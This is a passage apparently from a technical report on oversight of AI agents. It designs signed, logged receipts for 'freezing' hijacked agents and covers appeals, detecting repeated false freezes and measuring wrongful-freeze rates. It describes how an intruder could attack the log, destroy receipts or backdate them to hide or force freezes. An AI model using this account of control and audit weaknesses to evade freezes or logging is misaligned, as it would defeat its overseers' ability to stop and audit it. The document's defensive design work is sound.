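The gateway could refuse to carry out a freeze until the log confirms that it has recorded the receipt. Every freeze would then be recorded, but an intruder could attack the log to keep his own agent from being frozen. If the gateway doesn't wait, attacking the log no longer protects him, but someone with access to the gateway can freeze agents and keep the receipts from reaching the log.

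Certificate Transparency avoids a long wait by having the log answer each submission with a signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, called the maximum merge delay. The log may also present a version of itself that is out of date by as much as that delay, so a bad certificate can escape auditors for twice the delay. If a log of freezes used a ten-minute delay, a wrongful freeze could stay hidden from auditors for twenty minutes, which seems acceptable.

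A working log still has to issue the promise, and Laurie and colleagues allow logs to reject valid submissions temporarily during a denial-of-service attack. Certificate authorities can send a submission to several logs and use the first promises that come back. The manufacturer could do the same, but if an attacker cuts the gateway's outside connection, the gateway loses access to all the logs at once.

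With local signed buffering, the gateway can carry out a freeze without waiting for the log. It numbers and signs the receipt, saves it on its own disk, carries out the freeze and sends the receipt to the log when it can.

| Design | If an attacker disables the log | How a freeze could go unrecorded |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the log | No freeze takes effect | Only if the gateway ignores the rule |
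| Act, then send the receipt once | Freezes work | The message gets lost |
| Act, and keep a signed copy until the log confirms it | Freezes work | Someone destroys or controls the gateway before it sends the copy |

Writing the receipt adds almost no delay. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) found that each receipt of an agent's work averaged 1,876 bytes and took 0.19 milliseconds to write and 0.47 milliseconds to verify. Storage grew by 16.9 per cent. The times exclude sending the receipt to a remote log, which would probably take longer than writing and verifying it combined.

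A gigabyte holds about 530,000 receipts of roughly 2 kilobytes each. An attacker who sent 100 freeze orders a second would fill it in about an hour and a half, so the gateway should reserve space for orders from known senders.

Once the log is back online, an auditor can compare the stop service's orders with the gateways' receipts. An order without a receipt suggests that the freeze failed, while a receipt with no matching order suggests that the freeze was unauthorised. If the receipt numbers jump from 4,182 to 4,185, two receipts are missing. No such gap appears when the missing receipts are the most recent ones, so each gateway should regularly send the number and hash of its latest receipt to another machine. The log should also mark receipts that arrive late, because an intruder with the gateway's key could write a backdated receipt during the outage.

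Payments may call for a different rule. *Mandato* (2026) describes a proxy that enforces signed permissions on an agent's actions. The proxy is meant to log every call that reaches an outside service, even when parts of the system fail. The paper gives a plan for testing this but no results. Blocking any payment that can't be logged would make a hijacker's payments traceable, but anyone who disabled the log could stop the company's payments without forging a freeze order.

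Whether a release should wait for the log is harder to decide. If it has to wait, an attacker can cause a false freeze and prolong it by keeping the log down. If it doesn't, a fraudulent release may leave no trace. The manufacturer could allow a release during an outage if both approvers sign it and each keeps a copy on a separate device. An attacker would then have to destroy three copies, including the gateway's, to hide the release.

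### Appeals by the agent's owner

Suppose a hosting company freezes the invoice agent it rents to the manufacturer. The host should send the manufacturer the receipt at once, with proof that the receipt is in the log. The manufacturer can then argue that the evidence concerned another agent, that it has an innocent explanation, that the rule did not permit a freeze, or that the freeze has expired. Someone who had no part in the original decision should hear the appeal, and the result should get its own receipt.

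A hijacker may be reading the manufacturer's mail or may file the appeal himself. The host should keep the agent frozen or restricted while considering the appeal, and withhold details that would help him avoid the detector. The host can give the full evidence to a person whose identity it has confirmed through another channel.

Sometimes the receipt will be missing. When a lost record could have settled the matter, Zhao recommends a verdict of "undecidable" that names the record. If the manufacturer is appealing for compensation, the host should bear the uncertainty, because it was responsible for keeping the log and would otherwise profit from losing it. But a missing receipt should not be enough to release the agent, because a hijacker could then free a hijacked agent by deleting its receipt.

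### Spotting repeated targeting

When reviewers look at one freeze at a time, they can clear the same agent repeatedly without anyone noticing a campaign against it. Receipts let the company count freezes by agent, requester, rule and source of evidence.

Some agents will have several false freezes by chance. Suppose each of the manufacturer's 40 agents has an average of one accidental false freeze a quarter, at random. A particular agent has only a 2 per cent chance of four or more in a quarter, but there is a 54 per cent chance that at least one of the 40 will have that many. At least one agent would have six or more in only about 2 per cent of quarters. If the company treats four freezes as proof of an attack, it will start an unnecessary investigation about every other quarter.

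The pattern of false freezes is often more informative than their number. Three false freezes of an invoice agent deserve attention if they all trace back to invoices from one supplier, even though three is not unusual. Timing is weaker evidence of abuse, because honest false alarms also cluster at the end of the quarter. Comparing the invoice agent with other agents that are busy on the same days helps to distinguish deliberate freezes from honest false alarms.

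### Measuring wrongful freezes

A rate of wrongful freezes is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a share of. The hosting company in the earlier example, which froze agents only when two signals agreed, stopped about 3.8 hijacked sessions and 1 legitimate one a day. It could truthfully report that 21 per cent of its freezes were wrongful, or that it wrongly froze 1 session in 10,000. Customers need the first figure to judge how far to trust a freeze when it happens, and the second to judge how likely they are to suffer a wrongful one.

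The count of wrongful freezes also depends on which freezes the company reviews. Suppose it makes 200 freezes, reviews 150 and finds that 30 were wrongful. It might report 20 per cent, but the true figure could be from 15 per cent, if all the unreviewed freezes were justified, to 40 per cent, if none were. Owners are more likely to appeal against wrongful freezes, so the unreviewed ones are probably more often justified. The company could test this by reviewing a random sample of them. If it checked 20 of the remaining 50 and found one wrongful freeze, the best estimate for all 200 would be about 16 per cent.

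Of the companies discussed so far, Microsoft comes closest to publishing such a rate, but its 99 per cent precision figure describes how it sets a threshold, not how many devices it wrongly isolated. OpenAI has published no false-alarm rate for Control Room or for the monitor that pauses its models' sessions.

A vendor can improve its wrongful-freeze rate by freezing fewer agents, so it should also publish how many compromised agents it failed to stop and how long they kept running. It should also report how many agents were wrongly frozen more than once, because a campaign against one customer may not show up in an average. If the vendor published only quarterly totals, without a breakdown by rule, attackers would learn little about which forged evidence works.
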